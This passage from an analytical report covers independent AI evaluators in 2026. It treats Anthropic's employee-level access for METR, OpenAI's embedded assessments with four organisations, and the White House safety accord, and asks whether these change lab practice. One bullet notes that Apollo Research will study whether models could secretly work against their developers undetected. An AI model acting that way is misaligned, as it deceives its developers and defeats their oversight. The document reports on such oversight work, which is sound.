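Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove some details, such as customer data.

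The new terms are a real change from those METR worked under in October, when it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not remove anything.

Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outside evaluator with this much access can evidently publish an unwelcome finding, but it is not yet known whether the finding will change what Anthropic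 does.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
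- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.

Some of these projects are short. Apollo's will last four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

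Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read their messages would not have normal access. A count of companies that had "adopted" embedded evaluators would still include both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is another reason company-level adoption is hard to express as a percentage.

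The White House accord has set deadlines but produced few results so far. Six companies signed it at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord may already have had some influence on OpenAI, which said its assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

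These events count against simply applying the results from medicine to AI labs. Two leading labs opened themselves to outsiders within about two months of promising to, a bigger change than medicine's average effect of a few points would suggest. But the labs also faced other pressures. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, the government was asking for commitments, and each company could see what its rival had promised. We can't tell what the same arguments would have achieved without these pressures.

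After admitting evaluators, a lab still has to accept their findings and act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the company does not consider the findings when making decisions. No published result yet shows that embedded evaluators, the accord or the Illinois law has changed how often a lab runs safety checks.

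Evaluators could begin to fill this gap by choosing a few measures of practice in advance, such as the share of new models that a lab tests before its own staff use them. They could record each measure when they arrive and every few months afterward. If a lab introduced evaluators to its teams at different times, in random order, the teams still waiting would serve as a control group, which the public scorecards lack.
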